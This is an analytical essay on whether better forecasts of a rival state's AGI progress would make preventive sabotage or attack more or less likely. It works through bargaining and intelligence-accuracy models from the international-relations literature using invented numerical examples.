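# Would accurate forecasts of a rival's AI lead provoke preventive sabotage or attack?

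## What is a preventive attack, and why might a forecast of a rival's AI set one off?

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and is made when no attack by the rival is imminent. Historians have found this reasoning in decisions for war across nearly three thousand years, according to *Preventive War* by the political scientist Jack Levy. Scholars of international security have recently begun to ask whether the race to build advanced AI could lead to another such decision. Suppose a government's intelligence service reports that a rival will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, in twelve months. The rival's laboratories are training models, as they have for years, and nobody in its capital is planning an invasion. The leaders who read the report can wait, and perhaps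 face a far stronger state in a year, or they can sabotage or bomb the rival's AI projects now and accept the consequences. Would a more accurate forecast make them more likely to attack, or less?

The situation is invented, but governments are already asking for such forecasts. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee of its most senior officials and officers to analyse where AI is heading over several time horizons and assess whether adversaries of the United States are pursuing AGI. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027. Congress asked for options to defend against an adversary's use of AI and did not ask for plans to strike first. However, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise on when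 and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

### Prevention, preemption and the fear of a power shift

A preemptive attack is one made in the belief that the rival is about to attack. The attacker moves first in both preemptive and preventive attacks, and politicians often blur the two words, but the motives differ. In Levy's account, a state that preempts does not want a war, but thinks one is about to start and hopes to gain by striking first. A state that attacks preventively wants a war soon because it expects to fight on worse terms later. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that a preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not.

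Scholars disagree about how broadly to define "preventive". Levy limits it to military force and lists covert action among the alternatives to preventive war, arguing that a broader definition would group together things with different causes. Mueller deliberately uses a broader definition for AI, which covers missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and even the assassination of researchers, and excludes only the tools of normal peaceful competition. The broader definition suits this subject better, because a state worried about a rival's data centres would probably consider covert methods before air strikes, and the narrower definition would exclude those likelier cases.

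A preventive attacker fears a power shift, meaning a change in what each side could expect to win in a war. Such a shift can hurt a state even without a war, because a state that would do badly in one has to give way in negotiations, and its rival can raise its demands year after year. The rival doesn't have to overtake the state to provoke an attack. Levy observes that even a limited shift can do so, most often when it carries the rival across some threshold of military power. His non-nuclear example is Japan, which went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the trans-Siberian railway, once finished, would let Russia bring far more force to East Asia.

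For AI, the threshold writers have in mind is usually a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large and lasting enough to let its holder dominate its rivals. Many connect it with superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warns that merely pursuing it could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might also attack, to keep its competitors from getting it.

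### Why prevention leans so heavily on forecasts

Every use of force involves some guess about the future, but a preventive attack rests almost entirely on one. A state under invasion can see the enemy's troops. A state that preempts has signs to go on, such as mobilised units, and its forecast needs to hold only for a short time. A preventive attacker acts against a capability that may not exist for years and that the rival might never use against it. If the attack succeeds in destroying the rival's project, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right about when the project would produce AGI.

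In Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, the strength of the preventive motive depends on how fast a state expects its military power to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a later war is. These are all forecasts, as are the judgements that an attack would work and that waiting is safe. A state that waits is betting that its decline will stop or that its rival will turn out to be harmless. Levy quotes Bismarck's view that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death". The comparison counts against preventive war only if the death is less certain than the suicide, which is also a question about the future.

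### Four things a forecast can be about

A forecast that "China will win the AI race" or "America will win" combines four separate claims, and leaders could be well informed about one and ignorant of the others.

The most basic question is whether the rival will succeed at all. It may fail for technical reasons, or it may not be trying very hard. CNAS judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. Mueller raises the possibility that China's leaders would be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. If the rival was not building the feared capability, the attacker would suffer all the consequences of attacking without having prevented anything.

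The date a forecast gives matters too, because a near date leaves the threatened state less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. Levy argues that this makes a military response more likely. A date also gives the state a deadline for acting. Germany's generals in 1914 were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought alone. But they feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to beat Russia and France together, which gave them a reason to prefer war sooner.

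AI forecasters have said much less about how large the advantage would be than about when it would arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels. At the lower one, a state could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks critical infrastructure. At the upper one, which they call a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralize the rival's nuclear deterrent and do as it liked. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically give a state either advantage. The state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons and influence without sacrificing too much, which might not always work.

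Finally, Levy expects a permanent shift in power to provoke attack more readily than a temporary one, and cites Britain in the mid-1930s, whose leaders thought Germany's gain in relative power would pass and chose appeasement. Views differ sharply on how long an AI advantage would last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI systems that improve their successors could bring on an "intelligence explosion" and give one state a decisive advantage very quickly. It also reports the contrary opinion that espionage would make any such advantage short-lived.

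The intelligence report in the opening example covers only the first two of these claims. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has an 80% chance of building AGI within the year, that AGI, once built, has a 30% chance of bringing a very large advantage, and that such an advantage has a 50% chance of lasting. The chance of a decisive lead from AGI built within the year is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%. If the intelligence service became certain that the rival would build AGI within the year, the figure would rise only to 15%. A government could therefore spend heavily on predicting when a rival will reach AGI and still know little about whether AGI would give that rival a decisive lead.

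All four claims are forecasts, which differ from detecting what the rival is doing today. Most of what officials say in public about the AI race describes the present. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser under President Biden, put the American lead over China at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment names China as "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Both statements could be right without settling whether to expect a power shift. A six-month gap matters little if laggards can easily copy leaders, but it might be enough for a decisive lead if AI soon speeds up its own development by a large factor. Forecasting a power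 shift from the current gap therefore requires a theory of how AI progresses, and experts disagree widely about that.

### Sharp, accurate, and correct about the present

"Better forecasts" can mean several things, and the effect on the temptation to attack may depend on which one improves.

A sharp forecast puts most of its probability on a narrow range of dates or outcomes. "There is a 90% chance that the rival reaches AGI between October and December of next year" is sharp, while "some time in the next thirty years" is not. Sharpness doesn't depend on whether the forecast is accurate, so anyone can make a sharp forecast by confidently stating a narrow range.

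A forecast is accurate if it matches what happens or, when it gives probabilities, if those probabilities match how often such events occur. If an analyst gives each of ten breakthroughs a 30% chance and three of them happen, the forecasts were accurate, although none was close to certain. Leaders would learn something from such a record, but they would still doubt whether any particular breakthrough would happen.

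A forecast can also be sharp, putting nearly all the probability on a single outcome, and still be wrong. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Some AI forecasts may be wrong in the same way. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicts AGI for computer-based work by the end of 2027, Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Their definitions differ, which partly explains the spread. But if they meant the same thing, Brundage could be right only if the other two were wrong, and a government that had hired only one of the three would not know about the disagreement.

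Signal accuracy, the probability that an intelligence report about the rival is correct, is easy to overrate. Suppose ten of a hundred rivals are secretly close to AGI, and an intelligence service's reports are correct 80% of the time, both for those ten and for the other 90. The service will raise the alarm correctly about eight of the ten and wrongly about 18 of the 90. A government that attacked on every alarm would therefore be mistaken in 18 of 26 attacks, or more than two-thirds of them. At a signal accuracy of 95%, about a third of the alarms would be false.

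Exaggeration, as well as honest error, can make signals of a rival's progress less accurate. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a US government programme, proposes strictly separating the people who track rivals' progress from those who build AGI, because the builders have a reason to exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. A different official could see the same exaggerated claims as a reason to attack.

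### Two opposed intuitions

On one view, doubt keeps leaders from attacking, and an accurate forecast would remove it. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which may lower the risk of preventive war. They expect the risk to be much higher if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. If so, reliable intelligence and an agreed threshold would remove two reasons for restraint.

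Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes people who advise governments as caught in a trap, since teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could also make them readier to attack (*Import AI 430*, 2025). He was commenting on a RAND study by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which finds that an attack is most likely where leaders believe that AGI will bring decisive military advantages and that the first mover will keep them. A precise forecast could lead them to believe this whether or not it was accurate.

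An opposing view is that states attack out of fear and error, and that better foresight would reduce both. Kreps holds that "uncertainty rather than capability drives miscalculation". She argues that states assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival is building. On her account, the dangerous time is therefore the uncertain period before AGI arrives, and fast progress that everyone can observe would be safer than slow progress that is hidden. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The comparison is suggestive at best, because neither superpower attacked the other's weapons programme in those years, despite knowing so little. Her argument also assumes that rivals can observe such things as test results and the scale of training, which is a strong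 assumption about two governments that distrust each other.

The two intuitions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different situations. If the rival is not heading for a decisive lead, an accurate forecast should calm its neighbours, and Kreps is right. A precise but wrong forecast does the reverse, because it removes leaders' doubt without correcting their error. The case is harder when the rival really is about to gain a decisive lead and everyone can see it coming. Even with no misperception left to correct, the two governments may still fail to strike a bargain that would spare them both a war, because they face a commitment problem. The rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so the other may not believe its promises.

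## When is attacking now better than being weaker later?

### Why rational states can fail to strike a deal

War harms both sides, so before it starts there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. For example, a state that could expect to win 80% of a disputed territory by force would do better to accept 80% of it peacefully and avoid the losses of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why even sensible governments might fail to find such a settlement. They may have private information about their own strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. Or they may agree on all the facts but be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which is the commitment problem.

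Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state would promise to be generous later in return for being left alone while it is weak, but no court or police force will hold it to that promise. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it never expects the rival to attack. Preventive war can therefore happen even when neither government is greedy or wrong about what the other wants.

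Fearon's main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise never to press its interests in the Balkans so hard that it endangered Austria-Hungary. Nobody would have believed the promise, because a stronger Russia could have pressed harder and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon thinks this made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't argue that it alone caused the war. Levy likewise knows of no war for which the preventive motive was a sufficient cause. When the calculations below favour an attack, a government has a motive to attack but may have other reasons not to.

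Better information can correct a misjudgement without solving a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that some pairs of states would fight even if they understood each other perfectly, and that war between them becomes more likely as they learn more. His example is Britain before the Second World War. For most of the 1930s, British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made repeated concessions in the hope of satisfying him. They became readier to fight as they grew more confident that the concessions they were willing to make would not satisfy him.

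More generally, Powell argues that bargaining breaks down in this way when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. A rising state can compensate its rival for a small loss of power each year, but may be unable to compensate it for the same total loss all at once.

### A worked example with two periods

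The argument is easier to check with numbers. All the numbers from here on are invented for illustration.

Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The winner of a war in the first period keeps the prize for both periods, while the winner of a war in the second gets it for that period only. The declining state would win with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second, and a war would cost it c in either period. As in Fearon's model, the rising state makes the offers.

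By attacking now, the declining state can expect 2 × p1 − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rising state has no more reason to be generous, and will offer just enough to make fighting not worthwhile, which is p2 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p2 − c. The cost of war appears in both sums and cancels out, so the declining state attacks when

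2 × p1 > 1 + p2

provided that c is no larger than p2, since otherwise its threat to fight in the second period would be empty.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 in the first period (p1) to 0.2 in the second (p2), the prize is worth 1 in each period, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The declining state expects 1.3 from attacking and at most 1.1 from waiting, so it attacks. The rising state expects only 0.5 from the war, so both would do better if the declining state received 1.4 of the total prize and the rising state received 0.6. But the declining state can receive at most 1 in the first period, so it would have to receive the other 0.4 in the second, when the rising state could avoid war by offering only 0.1.

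Now suppose that neither state knows how far power will shift, and that p2 is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7, for an average of 0.45. Attacking now is worth 1.4 before costs and waiting is worth 1.45, so the declining state keeps the peace. Then both governments receive a perfectly accurate forecast of p2. If it is 0.7, there is no decline to prevent and peace continues. If it is 0.2, the declining state attacks. The forecast therefore raises the chance of war from zero to one half, even though neither state makes a mistake.

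The result depends on the numbers and is easy to reverse. With p1 at 0.7, the declining state attacks whenever it expects p2 to be below 0.4. If p2 is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, the average is 0.35, so the state attacks without waiting for a forecast. An accurate forecast would prevent half of these wars, because the state would not attack if it knew p2 was 0.5. The effect of a forecast therefore depends on whether the state expected p2 to be above or below 0.4 before receiving it.

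*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which a new military technology may or may not spread to a rival in any given period. Governments in the model act on the shift in power they expect, so they may attack to stop one that was never coming, or do nothing before a large one. Even an enormous shift will not provoke an attack if it seems unlikely to happen soon.

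In the two-period example, the cost of fighting doesn't affect the declining state's decision, but only because the rising state makes the last offer and can keep everything that peace saves. This makes war look easier to justify than it often is. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, so the costs do affect its decision. With a cost of 0.1 to each side, it would attack only if 2 × p1 exceeded 1 + p2 + 0.2. At p1 = 0.7 and p2 = 0.2, it would be indifferent between war and peace.

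Powell also works out when a declining state would attack if states care about the distant future almost as much as the present. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, the declining state will fight only to prevent a fall of more than 25 percentage points in its chance of winning. If a war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to justify it. This is a strong reason for caution about any attack that might escalate to nuclear war.

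A rising state might also escape the problem by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a power that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. Bas and Coe doubt that this would work for a technology that transforms the balance of power, because the necessary concessions would be large enough to threaten the survival of the state making them. Whether AI is such a technology is disputed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war, while Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider the probability low in absolute terms.

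### Attack or hold back: a calculation without bargaining

A forecast can affect the decision to attack even without bargaining. In *Preventive War*, Richard Posner (2004), then a U.S. federal judge, argued that a state should weigh the losses from war now against the harm it would prevent, allowing for the chance that the harm would never have come. He admitted that the likelihood and size of a future threat are hard to judge, as the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had just shown, but he did not find this a compelling argument against preventive war.

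Suppose a rival is either building the feared AI, and will succeed, or not building it at all. The threatened state would lose 100 if the rival succeeded. Attacking would certainly prevent this, but the state would lose 40. If the state thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival will succeed, its expected loss from holding back is 30, so holding back is better. Attacking is better if the chance is above 40%. At 50%, for example, the expected loss from holding back is 50.

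A government that needs to see at least a 40% chance that its rival is building the AI before attacking will not attack if it puts that chance at 20%. In 100 such situations, the rival really is building the AI in 20. If the government has an intelligence service whose signals are 70% accurate, the service raises the alarm in 14 of those 20 cases and in 24 of the 80 harmless ones. Only 14 of the 38 alarms, or 37%, are correct, so the government still never attacks. At 80% accuracy, there are 16 correct alarms and 16 false ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is now 50%, so the government attacks in all 32 cases, 16 of them by mistake. With perfect intelligence, it attacks only in the 20 cases where the rival is building the AI.

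By contrast, a government that starts out seeing a 60% chance that its rival is building something attacks in all 100 cases if it has no intelligence, including 40 in which the rival was building nothing. Perfect intelligence reduces the attacks to 60.

| Signal accuracy | Attacks per 100 cases, starting belief 20% | Mistaken attacks | Attacks per 100 cases, starting belief 60% | Mistaken attacks |
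|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intelligence | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 54 | 12 |
| 80% | 32 | 16 | 56 | 8 |
| 90% | 26 | 8 | 58 | 4 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

As accuracy improves, each government's attacks rise over some ranges and fall over others. The government that starts at 20% never attacks until accuracy passes roughly 73%, when an alarm becomes credible enough to act on. Its attacks then jump to about 36 in 100 and decline from there as false alarms become rarer. The government that starts at 60% attacks much less often once accuracy reaches about 69%, when a reassuring report becomes credible enough to hold it back. Its attacks then rise slowly, because a more accurate service misses fewer real projects.

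A government's starting belief therefore matters as much as the quality of its intelligence. If the government would not attack based on that belief alone, intelligence can only make an attack more likely, and if it would, intelligence can only make one less likely. Improving intelligence from mediocre to excellent can raise or lower the chance of an attack, as the table shows.

A government would want the better information in any case. At a starting belief of 20%, its expected loss is 20 without intelligence, 16.8 with an intelligence service that is 80% accurate, and 8 with a perfect one. These figures include only that government's own losses, not the harm to the rival's population and everyone else, so information that helps the attacker could easily leave the world worse off.

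The assumption that an attack certainly works is also optimistic. Levy notes that a strike may not be worth the risk if the rival can rebuild within a few years. If an attack has only a 50% chance of preventing the rival's success, the government must be at least 80% sure of the threat before attacking makes sense. A government that is 60% sure would now hold back without intelligence. But an alarm from an intelligence service that is 80% accurate would raise its belief to 86%, and it would attack. Intelligence can therefore lead this government to attack when success is uncertain, even though it made the same government less likely to attack when success was assured.

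### What waiting is worth, and how a date changes it

A real government can usually wait and decide again when it knows more, unlike the one considered so far, which decides only once. Crooked Timber's *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), a reply to Posner on an academic blog, argued that when leaders considered a preventive war and did not fight it, the danger often passed peacefully, while wars planned as quick victories often became long ones. The post cites historical experience but doesn't count cases, so it doesn't settle how often waiting turns out better. A second post, *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, makes the more useful point that the real alternative to attacking is to "wait and see", rather than to decide never to attack. In Iraq, that meant letting the weapons inspectors under Hans Blix finish their work.

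Suppose again that the government would lose 40 by attacking and 100 if the rival succeeded, that an attack always works, and that the government thinks there is a 60% chance that the project is real. Suppose also that it will know for certain in a year. If the rival cannot succeed within the year, the government can wait and attack only if the project proves real, for an expected loss of 60% of 40, or 24. That is 16 less than the loss from attacking today, because waiting avoids an attack on a harmless rival.

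The calculation changes if a real project might succeed before the year is out, because the government would then lose 100 instead of the 40 it loses by attacking. If a real project has a 30% chance of succeeding in that time, the expected loss from waiting is 34.8, so waiting is still better. At 50%, the expected loss rises to 42, and attacking at once is better. The two options are equal at about 44%.

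A forecast of the date can therefore change the decision even if it reveals nothing about whether the project is real. In the case with a 30% chance of early success, a government that always waits later attacks 42 real projects in 100 such situations, while another 18 succeed before it can act. Suppose forecasters can now tell it whether the project, if real, would finish within the year. In 30 of the 100 cases they say it would, and the government attacks at once, although 12 of those 30 rivals were building nothing. In the other 70 it waits, and later attacks the 42 projects that prove to be real. Attacks rise from 42 to 72. No project now succeeds before the government can act, but some of its attacks are mistaken, which never happened when it always waited.

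If the chance of early success is 50%, the same kind of forecast instead reduces the number of attacks. Without the forecast, the government attacks immediately in all 100 cases. With it, the government still attacks immediately in 50 cases, but in the other 50 it learns that the rival needs more time, so it has reason to wait and find out whether the project is real. It then attacks the 30 projects that are real, which brings the total to 80 attacks.

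In Bas and Coe's account of how this choice develops over several years, a state that already has a powerful technology would rather put off war until its rival is close to getting the technology too. But the longer it waits, the greater the risk that the rival succeeds unexpectedly. If the state can watch the rival's progress perfectly, it can wait until the last moment, when its incentive to attack is strongest. If it sees nothing, it has to consider many possible dates for the rival's success, and may never feel an urgent need to act.

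Suppose a rival is certain to succeed within the next ten years, and each year is equally likely. The chance of success is 10% in the first year, but if the rival has not yet succeeded, it rises to 20% in the sixth year and 50% in the ninth. A government that knew the exact year would face no risk until then and certain loss that year. A precise forecast of a distant date can therefore calm a government now but give it a deadline for acting later.

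A wrong forecast of when a rival will succeed can also prevent an attack. Bas and Coe suggest that in the late 1940s the United States held back from forcefully defending its nuclear monopoly partly because it expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) extends the analysis to a state that sees its rival's efforts and progress only imperfectly. Such a state still tends to wait until the rival's success seems imminent, and chance then plays a large part in whether the rival surprises it or it goes to war by mistake.

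With AGI, unlike the Soviet bomb, neither side would have the technology yet, a case Bas and Coe's earlier paper also covers. If each state is equally likely to get the technology first and would gain equally from it, neither expects its position to worsen on average, and in their model neither attacks. War becomes possible when one state expects to gain more than the other, and more likely if the states also fear a war once one of them has the technology. On this reasoning, a forecast that AGI is near for everyone is less dangerous than a forecast that one particular state will get it first. Bas and Coe add that uncertainty about which technologies are coming makes war less likely at this early stage.

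Apart from the danger of surprise, waiting can be expensive. Powell points out that a state may be able to deter its rival but find it ruinously expensive to do so year after year. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A government in that position might attack to end the expense, even if it was confident of deterring its rival.

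Leaders may also weigh the present against the future differently than their state's interests would warrant. Levy observes that leaders bear the political consequences of a war they start now, but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. This should make them, especially elected ones, more inclined to wait. But he also cites psychological research suggesting that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which could push the leaders of a declining state towards war. It is hard to say in general which tendency is stronger, and Levy notes that individual attitudes to risk are difficult to measure even in a single historical case.

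In all of these worked examples, the rival keeps building however closely its enemy watches. A real rival could hide its progress, stop building, or invite inspectors in. Bas and Coe show why it would want to hide its progress, since a government that waits until success looks imminent cannot time its attack if it cannot see how close the rival is. The conclusions may change considerably once the rival can respond. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) find in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* that highly accurate intelligence can then make a state less eager to attack.

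## Does better information invite attack once the rival can respond?

A rival that expects building the feared weapon to provoke an attack may decide not to build it. Before starting, its government would consider whether the work was likely to be discovered and what would happen if it were.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) start from this response in *Known Unknowns*. They point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. Scholars often trace preventive wars instead to rapid economic growth, which a state cannot easily call off. Their model predicts peace if the other side can see a military investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment and nobody has to carry out the threat.

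Poor intelligence changes this, because a state that could arm unnoticed may be tempted to do so before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. It may then hit a state that wasn't arming, since a state that refuses inspections looks much the same whether or not it is arming. Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way.

On this account, good intelligence prevents both the arming and the attack. But this conclusion comes from comparing perfect intelligence with imperfect intelligence, and no intelligence service has perfect intelligence. A government deciding whether to spend more on watching its rival needs to know what happens as its intelligence improves from poor to fair, or from fair to good.

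### A game between a bomb builder and an attacker

Jelnov and colleagues model this question with a country that wants a nuclear bomb (the target) and a stronger enemy that could destroy its facilities (the attacker). The target first decides in secret whether to build a bomb. If it doesn't build one, it can prove this by opening its facilities to inspectors, and the attacker then leaves it alone. If it keeps them closed, the attacker's intelligence service reports either "bomb" or "no bomb", with a fixed accuracy that both countries know. The attacker then decides whether to strike, and a strike always succeeds.

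In Jelnov and colleagues' numerical example, the two countries value the possible outcomes as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Value to the target | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Target builds, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| Target does not build, no attack | 0.15 | 1 |
| Target does not build, attack | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Target builds, attack | 0 | 0.7 |

This target wants the bomb so badly that being left in peace without one is worth little more to it than being attacked. The attacker would rather suffer the embarrassment of attacking a target that has no bomb (0.2) than let the target keep one (0). It prefers to strike whenever it thinks the chance that the target has a bomb is above about 53%.

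A target that opens its facilities also loses something, such as prestige at home or military secrets. Nine in ten targets would lose so much that they would rather be attacked, while the tenth would lose only 0.015. The attacker cannot tell which kind of target it faces.

If the target always built, the attacker would always strike, so the target would do better not to build. But if the target never built, the attacker would never strike, and building would be safe. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the target therefore randomizes whether to build and the attacker randomizes whether to strike.

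### Why weaker intelligence makes the attacker more aggressive

Suppose the attacker trusted its intelligence service and struck only after a "bomb" report. If the reports were 80% accurate, a target that built a bomb would escape detection one time in five, for an average payoff of 0.2. A target that did not build would be attacked by mistake one time in five, for an average payoff of 0.14. Building has the higher average payoff, so a target that refused inspection would build.

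The attacker has to reduce that temptation, and it can do so only by striking some targets that its own service has reported as having no bomb. In the equilibrium, it attacks after every "bomb" report and after 37.5% of "no bomb" reports. The target then gets the same payoff, 0.125, whether or not it builds. The attacker also has reason to doubt a "no bomb" report. About 82% of the targets that refuse to open are building, and the service misses a fifth of them, so the chance of a bomb after a "no bomb" report is still 53%.

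At 95% accuracy, by contrast, if the attacker believed every report, the target would stop building, because building would be worth only 0.05 to the target and not building almost 0.15. But the attacker, knowing this, would then assume that any "bomb" report was an error and ignore it, which would make building safe again. In equilibrium, the target builds about 6% of the time, and the attacker strikes after about nine in ten "bomb" reports and never after a "no bomb" report.

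The change comes at the accuracy at which a target would be indifferent if the attacker believed every report. Jelnov and colleagues' formula for this critical accuracy is

(1 − r1) / (1 − r1 + w1)

where w1 is the value to the target of peace without a bomb, and r1 the value of suffering an attack without one. With w1 = 0.15 and r1 = 0.1, the formula gives 0.857. The article prints 0.818, which appears to be a slip, as does the figure of 0.333 that it prints for the highest inspection cost a target would accept, where its formula gives 0.025. Neither slip affects the example, because 80% lies below both versions of the critical accuracy.

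The critical accuracy also depends heavily on the target's ambitions. It would fall to 64% if peace without a bomb were worth 0.5 to the target, and rise to 95% if that peace were worth only 0.05 and suffering an attack 0.01. A target that fears an attack more than it regrets going without the bomb never provokes the more aggressive behaviour, however poor the attacker's intelligence is.

### The example in numbers

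At 80% accuracy, Jelnov and colleagues put the overall chance of an attack at 73%. Out of 100 targets, 10 open their facilities, 74 build, and 16 do neither. The attacker strikes about 65 of the builders and 8 of the 16 that do neither. Jelnov and colleagues are most disturbed that the attacker still strikes 37.5% of the time when a target has built nothing and the intelligence service has correctly cleared it.

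The article works through only the 80% case. The other rows of the table below come from applying its formulas to the same payoffs. All figures are per 100 targets.

| Signal accuracy | Targets that build | Attacks | Attacks on targets that were not building |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intelligence | 48 | 81 | 38 |
| 60% | 57 | 78 | 28 |
| 80% | 74 | 73 | 8 |
| 85% | 87 | 77 | 3 |
| 90% | 11 | 18 | 8 |
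| 95% | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Below the critical accuracy, better intelligence hardly reduces the number of attacks. It mostly shifts them from rivals that aren't building to rivals that are. It also encourages building, because the attacker strikes fewer of the rivals its intelligence has cleared, so a builder that escapes detection is more likely to avoid attack. Above the critical accuracy, building drops sharply and attacks fall with it, from 77 in 100 to 18 in 100. The change would be less sudden between real governments, which don't know the exact accuracy of a report or each other's exact preferences. Still, the example suggests that moderately improving poor intelligence may do little to keep the peace.

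The small rise in attacks between 80% and 85% accuracy comes instead from targets that stop admitting inspectors. Once a closed but innocent target is fairly safe from attack, opening its facilities is no longer worth even a small cost. At 85%, the 10 targets that used to admit inspectors keep them out, and mostly build. Jelnov and colleagues prove that this happens however low the inspection cost, once intelligence is accurate enough. A government that improves its spying may therefore get less voluntary inspection.

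Mistakes also make up a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare. When intelligence is 80% accurate, about one attack in nine hits a target that was not building. At 95% accuracy, nearly half do, because so few targets are building that false alarms are almost as common as true ones.

Both countries nevertheless gain from better intelligence. As accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the attacker's expected payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.94 because it faces a bomb far less often. The expected payoff of a target unwilling to open its facilities rises from 0.125 to 0.148 because it is attacked far less often. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that the target would have an interest in improving its enemy's intelligence, for instance by leaking information. This contradicts the usual assumption that a state gains from keeping its rivals uncertain.

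### When the target does not know how well its enemy sees

In this game, the target knows how accurate its enemy's intelligence is, though few governments would disclose that about their own. In Ma and Biran's *Attacking a nuclear facility* (2023), only the attacker knows the accuracy, and both sides are no longer certain to gain from better intelligence. The target may lose from it, although the attacker never does.

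*Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019), an earlier working paper on a similar game, gives an example that shows why. The target knows only that the accuracy of the attacker's intelligence is between 50% and 100%, with every value equally likely. It goes by the average of 75% and builds two times in three when it refuses inspection. It cannot adjust this rate to the true accuracy, so if the accuracy is high, the attacker catches it more often when it builds. The target's expected payoff is 0.34 if the true accuracy is 60% and 0.13 if it is 95%.

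Intelligence therefore deters a target only as far as the target believes it is accurate. Ma and Biran find that when the target thinks the attacker's intelligence is more accurate, both sides behave less aggressively and conflict is less likely. Even an undeserved reputation for good intelligence can help. In the working paper, a target that overrates its enemy's intelligence seldom builds, and an attacker with a weak service knows this, so it may ignore warnings that the target is building and hold back. By the same logic, a government that secretly acquires an excellent source inside its rival's programme deters nothing until it shows the rival how much it knows, and it might lose the source by doing so.

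The target may also try to blind the intelligence service that watches it. In the working paper's example, a jamming technology that works half the time lowers the target's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.21 if the attacker knows about it, because the attacker then trusts "no bomb" reports less and strikes more often on weak evidence. The target would be better off scrapping the technology if it could prove that it had done so.

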